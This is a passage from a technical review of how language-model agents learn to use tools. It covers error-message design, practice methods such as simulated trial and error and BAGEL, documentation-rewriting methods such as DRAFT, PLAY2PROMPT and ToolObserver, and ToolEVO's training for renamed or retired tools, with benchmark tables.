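
Careful error messages may matter less for stronger models, because prior knowledge can replace missing information. A model that has read the documentation of many calendars will probably try `guests` or `invitees` early, so it may need only one or two more calls even when the message only names the bad field.

But this works only when the model can guess the answer. If the service had replaced `attendees` with one of 1,000 arbitrary codes, a model would need about 500 attempts on average unless the response or some other source narrowed the options. The missing-permission scenarios in Xu and Wu's experiment are similar. The model had to log in again even though the session was still active, and neither the generic message nor the stated cause pointed to that. Average recovery was 0% for all five models, including GPT-6 Astra, the strongest.

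Bad advice in an error message can also hurt stronger models more. In the expired-credentials case, the agents had a login tool they had already used earlier in the conversation. When the error message included an instruction to run a terminal command they couldn't run, GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell from 76% to 58%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 75% to 6%. Astra usually asked the user to fix the problem. Xu and Wu attribute this to newer models following written instructions more literally, which fits OpenAI's guidance. The evidence covers only five models from one company, so it's too early to call this a general trend.

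A server's developer can avoid the problem by naming one of the server's own tools in the message, since every caller can use those. An agent's developer can have a cheap model delete the advice before the agent reads it, which brought average recovery back up from 45% to 82%. Deleting the advice would backfire when the error is a missing permission, because the advice is then the only clue to the repair.

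## Practising on a tool before the real task

An agent that practises on a tool before a task has no request to work on, and aimless calls may not teach it much. Practice methods differ mainly in what they give the agent to do.

### Imagined requests and real calls

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, had a model make up the requests itself, a method they call simulated trial and error (STE). Only the requests are imaginary. The calls go to the live service, and the model reads its real responses. With a weather-forecast tool, one trial goes like this:

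1. The model reads the tool's description and invents a request, such as the UV index in Sydney for the next three days. Its instructions tell it to be specific and not to name the tool, since a user wouldn't know the name.
2. It tries to answer the request by calling the tool. After each call it reads the response, including any error, and decides whether to call again. It can make at most four calls.
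3. It writes an answer for the imaginary user and judges, yes or no, whether it succeeded.
4. It invents another request, using what it has just found out about the tool.

The model carries information between trials in two memories. The short-term memory holds the full transcripts of the current episode, which is a run of four trials, so the model can avoid a mistake it has just made. Each episode starts without the old transcripts because they would soon fill the context. The long-term memory covers all episodes but holds only the earlier requests and whether each one succeeded. The model sees this list before it invents a request, with an instruction to try something different.

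Wang and colleagues ran 15 episodes for each of 50 APIs, which gives 60 requests per tool. GPT-3.5 explored the tools, and GPT-4 then discarded trials whose answers were uninformative, went beyond what the tool had returned or relied on unsuitable calls. The researchers kept the request, the last call, its result and the answer from each remaining trial. They dropped earlier failed calls, so the examples show how to use the tool but not how to recover from an error. GPT-3.5 reworded the requests until there were about 140 examples per tool, or roughly 7,000 in all.

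A developer can add the eight examples most similar to the user's request to the prompt, next to the tool descriptions, or fine-tune a model (continue its training) on all the examples. The fine-tuned models worked without any tool descriptions. Omitting the descriptions makes each request cheaper, but it also means that the model gets no updated information if the tool changes.

### What the practice added

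The table gives the percentage of correct calls. All of these models date from 2023.

| Model | No practice | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 76.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5 | 75.6 | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 47.9 | 76.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.7 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 |

After fine-tuning, a model with seven billion parameters did as well as GPT-4 given examples. General training in tool use helped much less. ToolLLaMA-v2, a Llama model trained on 126,000 examples covering many tools, scored only 37.3%.

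Some of the small models' improvement came from formatting calls correctly. Mistral-7B wrote valid calls 61.7% of the time before practice and 99.1% after fine-tuning. GPT-4 wrote valid calls 96.1% of the time without practice, so current models probably have little to gain from practising the format.

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing one at a time and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the resulting examples. Llama's score fell from 73.3% with the full method to 50.5% when the exploring model didn't receive the tool's responses. It fell to 53.9% without the short-term memory, 59.7% without the long-term memory and 60.1% without the exploring model's judgement of its own success.

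Trials with a weather tool that doesn't accept weekdays show what the two memories do. With both, the model never asked about a weekday, and it explored 16 kinds of information, from humidity to sunset times. Without the short-term memory, it kept asking about weekdays, in more than half of its 60 requests, and the share of successful trials fell from 78.3% to 51.7%. Without the long-term memory, it repeated itself, and only 71.7% of its requests were about distinct subjects.

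### Forgetting earlier tools

Fine-tuning a model on new tools can make it worse at using the old ones. Wang and colleagues split the 50 tools into four batches and trained a Llama model on one batch after another. It scored 80.6% on the first batch right after training on it, but 1.7% after training on the second.

They then tried replay, which means mixing old examples into each new round of training. They used 10% of the examples for every earlier tool, plus 2,000 examples of general instructions. With replay, the score on the first batch was 76.1% after the second round and 65.0% after the fourth. Across all tools, the model finished at 72.8% with replay and 34.7% without it. A model that learned all the tools at once scored 74.1%.

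Replay preserves whatever the old examples contain, including mistakes. If a tool has changed since the practice, replay also reinforces the outdated calls, so the developer has to find and replace those examples first. Wang and colleagues list unlearning outdated tools as an open problem.

### Why the scores may flatter the method

Wang and colleagues drew the test requests and the practice examples from the same exploration. For each tool, they set aside 15 random trials for testing, corrected them by hand and used the rest for practice. In the weather run, one request is about the chance of rain in San Francisco over the next three days, and another is about the next five. A test request could therefore be nearly identical to a practice example. The comparison of memories may have the same problem if every version was tested on requests drawn from the complete method.

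The short-term memory probably also biases the practice examples. It steers the model away from requests that fail, so the weather examples contain no questions about Thursday's weather. Real users often ask such questions, and this practice wouldn't have taught the agent how to convert "Thursday" into something the tool accepts.

A call counted as correct if its tool and arguments matched those of a reference call. Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether the call solved the user's problem, because most of the tools return information that changes from day to day. They examined 30 of GPT-4's errors and found that 36.7% were hard to judge. For example, GPT-4 searched Google for the causes of climate change, while the reference call used Wikipedia. With practice examples in the prompt, that share fell to 16.7%. Part of GPT-4's gain may therefore come from learning which of two suitable tools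 the reference calls used.

The tools were also fairly easy. Wang and colleagues picked 40 of the 50 because ChatGPT's calls to them succeeded most often in a small pilot. Each request needed only one call. The tools mostly look things up, so a failed trial did no harm, whereas an agent that practised this way on an email tool would send real emails.

### Practice tested on other people's tasks

A model that invents requests before using a tool tends to ask for what it already expects the tool to do. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the agent first take some steps without any instruction, and a model then writes the instruction those steps would have fulfilled.

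Suppose the agent clicks around in a calendar and happens to move a meeting. The instruction might be "Move Security Review to Friday". The agent now carries out that instruction from the beginning, which can remove pointless clicks, and the model writes a new instruction for the new steps. In symbols, where `~` means "sampled from":

```
instruction(t) ~ p_label( · | steps(t) )
steps(t+1)     ~ p_agent( · | instruction(t) )
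```

The loop ends when the model judges that the instruction and the steps match, or after five rounds. The matching pairs become examples for the prompt, as in STE.

Murty and colleagues tested this on ten hard tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of small web pages on which an agent has to do things like pick a date or book a flight. The average score rose from 46.8 to 61.0. It rose only to 56.0 when the model invented the instruction first, and to 53.0 when the agent acted first but the loop didn't repeat. The gain was only about two points on ToolQA, a set of questions that require databases, calculators and other tools. The agent also attempted fewer invalid actions on both benchmarks, with the average on the date task, for example, falling from 1.3 to 0.1.

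Unlike STE's test, these benchmarks have their own instructions, and the practice didn't always match them. All the practice flights were in December, while the test flights were spread more evenly over the year. In one part of ToolQA, the practice questions asked for descriptions of research, but the test questions asked for specific numbers from scientific papers. The agent got none of those test questions right, with or without practice.

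In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept rules instead of examples. In their function-calling experiment, a model reads the documentation and writes ten goals for each group of functions, aimed at finding unexpected behaviour. An agent pursues these goals with actual calls, and a model writes a short rule summarising what each call changed. Another model deletes the trivial and repeated rules. The remaining rules stay in the agent's context during every later task.

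With these rules, GPT-4.1's score rose from 55.5% to 64.0% on BFCLv3, an existing benchmark of function calls over several turns. The benchmark checks both the calls and the state they leave the system in. The result therefore avoids two weaknesses of STE's test: the shared source of the requests and the reliance on matching calls. Deleting the trivial rules accounted for three points of the gain.

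Results were more mixed on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. Success on tasks that span several sites rose from 2% to 23%, although there are only 48 such tasks. On three of the five individual sites, success fell by three or four percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rules add little when a site works as expected, and that the longer prompt may hinder the model.

The average gains in both studies are smaller than STE's. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it fits the suspicion that STE's test was too similar to its practice. Chen and colleagues' rules could also be added to a tool's documentation, where every agent would see them.

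### Training a model to explore

None of these methods trains the model to explore well. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration as a separate ability and then trained it. They gave agents up to 100 steps and no task in three simulated text worlds: a household, a science lab and a crafting game.

For each world, a program lists checkpoints from the simulator's internal state. These are places the agent can reach, objects it can find and actions that work. The measure, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC), is the share that the agent discovers:

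```
ECC = checkpoints discovered / all checkpoints
```

The program decides which checkpoints count by matching text in the agent's history, so no model has to judge.

Each explorer also wrote a summary of what it found. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with and without that summary. The table gives averages over the three worlds.

| Explorer | Coverage (%) | Change in Qwen3-4B's task success (points) |
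|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Ordinary training on tasks made both Qwen models worse at exploring. In one bedroom, a model trained this way looked around once and reported that it was done. All the small models explored so poorly that using their summaries led to slightly lower success than no exploration.

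Ye and colleagues address this by rewarding coverage directly. They use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes above-average attempts more likely, with five attempts at tasks for every attempt at exploring. A task attempt earns a reward if it succeeds, and an exploration attempt earns a reward equal to its coverage.

Qwen3-4B succeeded on 73.9% of tasks after training on tasks alone and 77.2% after training on a mix of tasks and exploration. Exploring before the task raised the second figure to 79.5% but did not help the model trained only on tasks. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from better behaviour during the task itself. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. Reversing the ratio in the mix, to five exploration attempts per task attempt, lowered success on household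 tasks after exploring from 92.7% to 73.2%.

In a test similar to using a changed tool, Ye and colleagues altered the household after training. They moved objects, added lookalikes or changed what an action required, so that a container that used to be open now had to be opened first. The model trained only on tasks did much worse in the altered versions. The model with mixed training had the smallest drop in performance when it could explore first.

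This would be harder with web APIs, because measuring coverage requires a complete list of what there is to discover, and an outsider can't read that from a company's server. A schema supplies part of the list, such as the operations and optional arguments, but not the undocumented behaviour that practice is supposed to reveal. A developer could train a model on simulated services and hope it explores real ones just as well, but Ye and colleagues didn't test that.

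### Where strong models stop exploring

Claude Opus 4.5's high coverage suggests that stronger models are already good at exploring. They do less well when they must work out hidden rules by experiment. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 20 new text games whose rules are unfamiliar or defy common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't.

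The models played each game five or ten times and could use what they had learned in earlier rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both improved by more than 20 points between the early and late rounds. Opus 5.5's peak scores averaged 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the best human players. This comparison favours the humans, because their figure takes the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game. Over all rounds, those same players averaged 53.5 and Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0.

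Agents often stopped experimenting once they had something that partly worked. In a game about making gems, an agent running Opus 5 failed several times to make a more valuable gem, decided that it couldn't be done and went back to recipes it knew. In another run, after one combination failed, a method that turns experience into rules produced a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent practising on a calendar could make the same mistake and note, after one rejected date, that the tool doesn't accept dates.

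Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the interactions behind it, so that the agent can check the evidence later. They also found that with one model, Kimi K3, complete records of earlier rounds worked better than summaries. But with Opus 5, two of the summary methods reached higher peak scores than complete records did.

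## Rewriting a tool's documentation from observed behaviour

A developer can move an agent's findings from its notes into the tool's description, where other models can use them. This changes the text those models read but not their weights.

Many tool descriptions need rewriting. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) covers 10,831 MCP servers, thousands of which have descriptions that explain parameters wrongly or leave out what the tool returns. When the researchers introduced such faults on purpose, models selected different tools. Faults in describing what a tool does had the largest effect.

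### One revision of the calendar's description

To rewrite a tool's documentation, a model calls the tool, compares the results with the existing description and revises the description. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to correct or reaches a limit.

Suppose the lenient calendar server has this outdated description:

```
calendar_create_event: Creates an event.
  title, date, start_time
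  attendees: list of email addresses
```

The agent creates a test event with its own address under `attendees`, and the server returns "accepted". The agent then fetches the event. It finds an empty field called `guests` and a `duration_minutes` of 30, neither of which the description mentions. It creates a second event with its address under `guests` and a duration of 60, and this time the stored event matches the call. The revised description might be:

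```
calendar_create_event: Creates an event. The reply "accepted" does not
show that the server stored every field.
  title, date, start_time
  guests: list of email addresses (the server ignores "attendees")
  duration_minutes: 30 if omitted
```

Without the read-back, "accepted" would have seemed to confirm the old description. A revision can only be as good as the observations behind it.

### DRAFT

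Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Mastery*, automated the loop in a method called DRAFT. In the main experiments GPT-4o does three jobs in each round:

1. As explorer, it reads the current description, invents a request and calls the tool.
2. As analyser, it compares the response with the description and suggests corrections, additions and cuts.
3. As rewriter, it produces a new description and proposes what to explore next.

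To keep the requests varied, a program turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier requests. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.9, where 1 is the maximum, the explorer has to write a different request.

A second rule decides when to stop. It compares the new description with the previous one by meaning and by wording:

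```
Δ = (embedding similarity + BLEU) / 2
```

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 1. DRAFT stops when Δ, the average of the similarity and BLEU scores, exceeds 0.75, or after five rounds. With a similarity of 0.96 and a BLEU score of 0.50, Δ is 0.73 and the loop continues. If BLEU rises to 0.60, Δ is 0.78 and the loop ends. This rule only detects that the text has stopped changing, so if the model overlooks the same mistake twice, DRAFT may stop with the mistake still in place.

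Qu and colleagues tested DRAFT on 54 movie APIs from TMDB, 40 music APIs from Spotify and the hardest part of ToolBench, a large benchmark built on real web APIs. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the model called the right tools in the right order, even if it also made extra calls.

| Model using the tools | TMDB, original → revised | Spotify, original → revised | ToolBench, original → revised |
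|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 → 62 | 25 → 44 | 35 → 47 |
| Llama-3-70B | 72 → 86 | 26 → 67 | 41 → 53 |
| GPT-4o | 71 → 88 | 28 → 70 | 37 → 51 |

The Spotify gains are probably smaller than they look, because a method that used the original documentation and searched through alternative sequences of calls reached 65% with GPT-4o and 63% with Llama.

On TMDB, GPT-4o scored 88% with both rules, 84% without the rule on variety, and 80% when DRAFT always ran all five rounds. Scores generally rose over the first few rounds and then fell. Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to redundant text and overfitting.

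DRAFT records only one call per round, so each description rests on at most five calls and risks overfitting to them. If all five test meetings happened to last 30 or 60 minutes, the rewriter could conclude that the calendar accepts only multiples of 30. The rule on variety makes this less likely, but it compares whole requests and doesn't check that each argument has varied.

### PLAY2PROMPT

DRAFT never tests whether a new description works better than the old one. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds such a test, using examples it generates itself.

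Simulated trial and error, from the previous section, starts with an imagined request, which the tool may be unable to fulfil. PLAY2PROMPT starts with the call. A model tries different arguments, reads the errors and continues until it has some valid calls. It then writes a question that each result answers. The method scores each example by its quality and its difficulty:

```
score(example) = quality − λ × success with the original documentation
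score(documentation) = average success on the examples
```

λ sets the weight given to difficulty. The method favours examples that the model gets wrong with the original documentation, then searches for documentation that helps the model get them right. In each round it proposes several revisions based on the remaining errors and keeps the highest-scoring ones. At the end, the model that does the real tasks receives the best documentation and some of the examples.

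Fang and colleagues used StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench that replaces unreliable APIs with simulated ones so that results are repeatable. The table shows the percentage of the benchmark's 790 requests that each model solved.

| Model | Original | New documentation only | New examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 57.9 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.1 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
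| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 65.9 |

For all three models, the examples helped more than the rewritten documentation. Imitating a concrete call may be easier than applying a rule. GPT-4o gained only about two points from both together.

On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests calls to Python functions and web APIs, PLAY2PROMPT raised GPT-4o's average from 92.4% to 94.9%, but the model's score on the web APIs fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. When Fang and colleagues randomly removed about half of the parameter descriptions, GPT-3.5's average dropped from 87.0% to 77.8%. PLAY2PROMPT brought it back to 87.3%.

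The method explores each tool separately, so it can miss rules about how tools work together. Its test also depends on recognising a valid call. On the lenient calendar server, a call with `attendees` would look valid, and the wrong description would score better on an example built from it.

### Tools with almost no documentation

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, tested how far a model can get by rewriting a tool's documentation when it starts with almost no information. A careful author could have filled some of the gaps in the documentation. Others concern behaviour that even a tool's maker can't fully describe, such as how a search engine ranks its results. *When Tool Documentation Falls Short*, a blog post from Samaya AI, where most of the researchers work, gives the example of a market-data service that seems to return live prices but is an hour behind.

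The benchmark has three environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | What the researchers hid |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Answers 150 requests, each with two to four functions | The functions' real names, plus their descriptions, their parameter names or both |
| Chess | Picks a tool each turn, and the tool picks the move | Which phase of the game each tool plays well, or how strong each tool is |
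| Long search | Answers 747 difficult questions over many searches | Which part of a document collection each of nine search tools covers |

The chess version with phases has four tools with identical interfaces. Each plays strongly in one phase (the opening, middlegame, endgame or late endgame) and makes random legal moves in the others. The other chess version has three engines that differ only in strength. The search environment also has a second version, which adds a tenth tool that searches the whole collection.

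EasyTool, an earlier method, has a model condense and restructure existing documentation without calling the tool, so it has little information to use when that documentation is sparse. PLAY2PROMPT calls the tools, but one at a time and outside any real task. Hallinan and colleagues' ToolObserver learns from attempts at whole tasks.

For function calling, ToolObserver works on the user's own request. The agent attempts the request, then an editor model, which is never given the correct answer, reads the calls and responses and updates the descriptions of the functions the agent used. The agent tries again with the new descriptions, and the process repeats until the editor changes nothing, up to a limit of ten rounds.

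In chess and search, every task uses the same tools, so the agent can practise on separate training tasks (200 chess positions and 83 search questions). The editor reads ten attempts at a time, along with the correct answer or a chess engine's evaluation of the position. It writes new descriptions for each batch, then merges them and keeps the claims that recur. Unlike PLAY2PROMPT, ToolObserver therefore needs labelled training tasks in these two settings.

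When the functions had only labels such as `function_1`, GPT-5 completed 80% of the requests with ToolObserver and 44% with PLAY2PROMPT. When it had the real descriptions but no parameter names, it initially completed none because it kept calling functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised this to 86%, compared with 95% when it had accurate documentation. The error messages probably helped a lot, since Python's standard error for a missing argument names the argument.

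PLAY2PROMPT used about 1.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to explore the functions in the hardest version, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, and 3.5 times as many in the easiest comparison. But PLAY2PROMPT documents the tools once, in advance, while ToolObserver starts over for each request in this environment. If many requests used the same tools, the difference would shrink and might reverse. ToolObserver also attempts the user's request several times before the attempt that counts, so a calendar agent could invite Grace to the same meeting three times.

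The gains were smaller in the other two environments. The table gives the percentage of turns on which GPT-5 chose the best chess tool or the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Test | No useful description | EasyTool | PLAY2PROMPT | ToolObserver | Accurate description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, four phases | 23.5 | 23.2 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess, three strengths | 24.9 | 24.9 | 0.25 | 29.1 | 100 |
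| Search, nine tools | 18.1 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Search, ten tools | 21.8 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

With nine search tools, ToolObserver closed most of the gap to accurate documentation and cut the average number of searches from 10.0 to 6.3. With ten tools, it answered only about two more questions out of 747. That is about 5% of the gap, though Hallinan and colleagues call it a significant part.

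The smaller model, GPT-5-mini, scored 7.1% with EasyTool on the nine search tools and 3.2% with ToolObserver. Hallinan and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, which is hard to accept because the scores correspond to roughly 53 and 24 correct answers.

### False rules in useful descriptions

PLAY2PROMPT's score of 0.25% in chess shows that a description can be accurate and still mislead. Its description of the strongest engine was correct about the input format but vague about the engine's strength. GPT-5 almost always chose the second-strongest engine, which had a more specific description.

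ToolObserver wrote more about when to use each engine, and some of it was wrong. The opening engine plays at random once enough pieces have left the board, but ToolObserver's description recommends it for simplified positions, "especially endgames", and doesn't mention openings. In the version with three strengths, ToolObserver described the weakest engine as a specialist in quick tactical gains and the strongest as a solid defender, although the engines were designed to differ only in strength.

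The editor had weak evidence for these claims. The agent could use several engines during each ten-move practice game, so the editor had trouble telling which one had improved the position. It also had instructions to say what set each tool apart, and a model with such instructions may produce a distinction whether or not the evidence supports one. Merging the batches removes claims that occur only once or twice, but not mistakes that the same setup causes repeatedly.

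Even so, GPT-5 chose the right phase engine more often with these descriptions than without them. A higher score therefore shows that a set of descriptions is useful on the whole, but not that each sentence is true.

Similarity to the original documentation isn't a reliable measure of usefulness either. In the hardest function-calling version, ToolObserver's text from the GPT-5 runs was less similar in meaning to the original than PLAY2PROMPT's (0.44 compared with 0.51), but it led to far more successes. One likely reason is that ToolObserver describes only the functions the agent has tried, and a request may need just one of them.

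### Rewriting without trial calls

Trial calls aren't always possible, because a tool may be new, handle private data or cause damage. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace-Free+, a method for training a small model to rewrite a tool's description using only the existing text and schema. A trace is a record of calls and responses.

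The training still relies on traces. An agent worked through 2,189 invented requests with 991 tools, and strong models used its failures to write better descriptions. The small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then learned to reproduce those descriptions. Most early training examples included a summary of the traces, but most later ones left it out, so the model had to infer what tools of that kind usually require.

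One tool, for example, finds the year a scientific work was published. An agent asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation entered the name of the law and did not get the year. Once the tool's description specified the work's full title as the input, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and the call was correct.

Guo and colleagues tested the rewritten descriptions with GPT-4.1 on tools that the rewriting model hadn't seen. They compared the rewritten descriptions with the original text and with a version that a strong model wrote from general guidelines. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

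| Test | Original | General guidelines | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5 | 41.5 | 44.6 |
| TMDB | 49.5 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Spotify | 34.9 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

In these tests, a program called the correct tool at each step even if the agent had chosen another, so one mistake couldn't affect the next step. In a separate test without this help, agents had up to 150 additional tools to choose from. Trace-Free+ had its largest advantage here, improving success by an average of 61% over the original descriptions.

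These results don't extend to tools whose schemas have become wrong. Before running the tests, Guo and colleagues corrected some schemas that disagreed with the servers. If the calendar's schema still listed `attendees` after that field stopped working, Trace-Free+ would probably write a clearer explanation of it.

The method can also add rules of its own. A tool that rates how walkable an address is had a `format` field whose description was copied from an unrelated movie API. Trace-Free+ replaced this with the rule that the value must be `json` or empty. Guo and colleagues present this as a correct inference, but they acknowledge that the model sometimes invents limits that the server doesn't enforce. They haven't measured how often this happens. An invented limit is hard to discover because agents that obey it never make the call that would disprove it.

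### Whether a revision helps other models and tasks

A tool description written by one model usually helps other models. GPT-4o's revisions in DRAFT also improved the results of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B. Llama's revisions helped all three models, though less than GPT-4o's did. On BFCL, Trace-Free+ improved the scores of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but by at most 2.4 points.

EasyTool has a less consistent record. It helped GPT-4o in Qu and colleagues' ToolBench test, but lowered the same model's average from 62.8% to 61.1% in Fang and colleagues' test on StableToolBench. Guo and colleagues found it also did worse than the original descriptions on the same benchmark with GPT-4.1. They blame instructions that EasyTool's developers had tuned for older models.

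The editor's quality matters more when the agent is weaker. On part of the function-calling test, GPT-5-mini succeeded 62% of the time when GPT-5 edited the tool descriptions and 54% when it edited them itself. GPT-5's success rate fell by only two percentage points when GPT-5-mini was the editor.

A revision can also fix some requests and break others. To guard against this, the method in *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) changes one tool's documentation at a time, reruns a set of validation tasks and keeps the new text as a candidate only if the success rate hasn't fallen. A model also examines the tasks that got worse, since an unchanged average can hide them. These checks can't detect a false rule that doesn't affect any of the validation tasks.

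More rounds of revision help mainly when the first description contains very little. In Hallinan and colleagues' function-calling test, success rose gradually over several rounds when the agent had only anonymous labels, but levelled off almost at once when it had parameter names. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports that in a commercial system, one rewrite based on cases where the agent chose the wrong skill produced most of the available improvement. The rewrite was meant only to help the agent choose the right skill, which is easier than discovering an undocumented argument.

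A revised description can still go out of date, and *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (2024) updates descriptions to handle later changes. For the calendar, a developer could save the two test calls and repeat them on a spare calendar whenever the service releases a new version.

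## Recovering after a tool is renamed, restructured or retired

An agent with an out-of-date description of a changed tool has to learn about the change from the service, usually through an error. An agent with a current description may still have to choose among more tools, add a step or manage without a tool that has been removed. Researchers describe tests of either situation as tests of adapting to changed tools, but a good score on one kind is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on the other.

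### When only an error reveals the change

*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* examines agents whose tool descriptions are out of date, and introduces a benchmark, ToolQA-D, and a training method, ToolEVO.

ToolQA-D contains questions about seven collections of data, such as flights, coffee prices and a personal agenda. The test has 700 easy questions and 730 hard ones. An agent answers them with a dozen tools that search text, filter databases or run code. The researchers had GPT-4 alter the tools' names, arguments and response formats, which gave them three sets of tools. Three of the tools look like this in each set:

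| Purpose | Original set | Changed set for training | Changed set for testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a database | `LoadDB` with `DBName` | `InitializeDatabase` with `DatabaseName` | `Init_DB` with `DatabaseName` |
| Filter it | `FilterDB` with `condition` | `Apply_Database_Filters` with `condition1`, `condition2` | `DoFilter_OnDatabase` with `filterCriteria1`, `filterCriteria2` |
| Run Python code | `PythonInterpreter` with `Python` | `Execute_Python_Script` with `PythonCode` | `Process_Python_Code` with `python_execute_Code` |

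The server can run any of the three sets, but the model always starts with the original descriptions and three worked examples in the old form. Some changes go beyond names. The original filter takes all its conditions in one string, while the changed versions take each condition in its own field. The changed code tools reject any program that doesn't begin with a required phrase.

The server returns two kinds of error. If a call would have worked with the original tools, the model gets a deprecation error, which names the new tool, lists its arguments and gives an example. Other bad calls cause an invocation error, which can be as vague as "Your action is filtered due to some error in content."

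### How ToolEVO finds and learns recoveries

ToolEVO trains a model on its own successful attempts to answer questions with changed tools. It finds these attempts with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. Each node in the tree is one tool call, together with the model's reasoning and the tool's response. The search repeats four steps:

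1. **Selection.** Starting from the question, the program follows the highest-scoring calls until it reaches a node that it hasn't expanded yet.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes five possible next calls from that node.
3. **Simulation.** The model continues from one of the five until it gives an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program updates the average reward and the number of visits for each call on the path.

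The score that guides the selection is

```
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))
```

where *s* is the conversation so far and *a* is a possible next call. Q is the average reward of the attempts that went through that call, and P is the probability the model gave it. N(s) counts visits to the node and N(s, a) counts how often the search made that call from there. The constant *c*, here 1.25, sets the weight of exploration. The second term shrinks each time the search repeats a call, so other calls eventually get a turn.

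Suppose the search has passed through a node nine times. On eight of those visits it repeated the old call, which the model gives a probability of 0.6, and every attempt failed. That call now scores −1 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 3/9 = −0.75. A call to the new tool has a probability of only 0.2, but the search has never tried it. It therefore scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/1 = 0.75, so the search tries it next.

When a call fails in ToolEVO, the model uses the error message to write a likely explanation and then tries again from the same point, which the researchers call self-reflection. Some earlier methods backtracked or stopped instead. After its first successful call to a new tool, the model can call `UpdateTool` to add that tool's description to the context. The old description stays in the context, and the next question starts with only the original descriptions.

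The researchers ran the search on the changed training set and kept up to four successful paths per question. They then fine-tuned each model on its own paths, 27,823 for Llama3-8B and 32,034 for Qwen2-7B. For comparison, they trained a static version of each model on somewhat more paths, collected in the same way from the original tools. They used the search only to collect training data. During the test, every model wrote one call at a time and could use `UpdateTool`.

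### What the training achieved

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with the original tools and with the changed set that no model had trained on.

| Model | Easy, original | Easy, unseen changes | Hard, original | Hard, unseen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no extra training | 35.5 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama3-8B, static training | 70.2 | 20.4 | 29.5 | 9.0 |
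| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 61.6 | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, no extra training | 48.2 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, static training | 68.8 | 47.8 | 30.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 65.3 | 31.5 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

The models trained with ToolEVO kept most of their accuracy when the tools changed, and they did about as well as the static models with the original tools. The researchers conclude that static training makes a model rely too much on its tool descriptions. In a sample of 50 failures by the static Llama model, 78% came from repeatedly calling a retired tool despite the errors, compared with 2% for the ToolEVO version. Even so, both static models did better on the unseen changes than the same models without extra training, though much of the benefit of static training was lost.

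GPT-4o lost only three points on the easy questions without special training, so following an error that names the replacement isn't hard for a capable model. On the hard questions it lost a third of its score. The researchers suggest that a difficult task leaves a model less attention for noticing changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the hard questions with changed tools than either small model after ToolEVO training.

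The researchers also removed parts of the method and repeated the test on the unseen changes with Llama3-8B. Without `UpdateTool`, the score fell from 61.6% to 55.4% on easy questions and from 28.3% to 21.9% on hard ones. It fell much further, to 41.7% and 15.5%, when the model still reflected on deprecation errors but not on invocation errors. Learning a tool's new name was apparently easier than working out how to call it correctly, which the model often had to do with only a vague error message.

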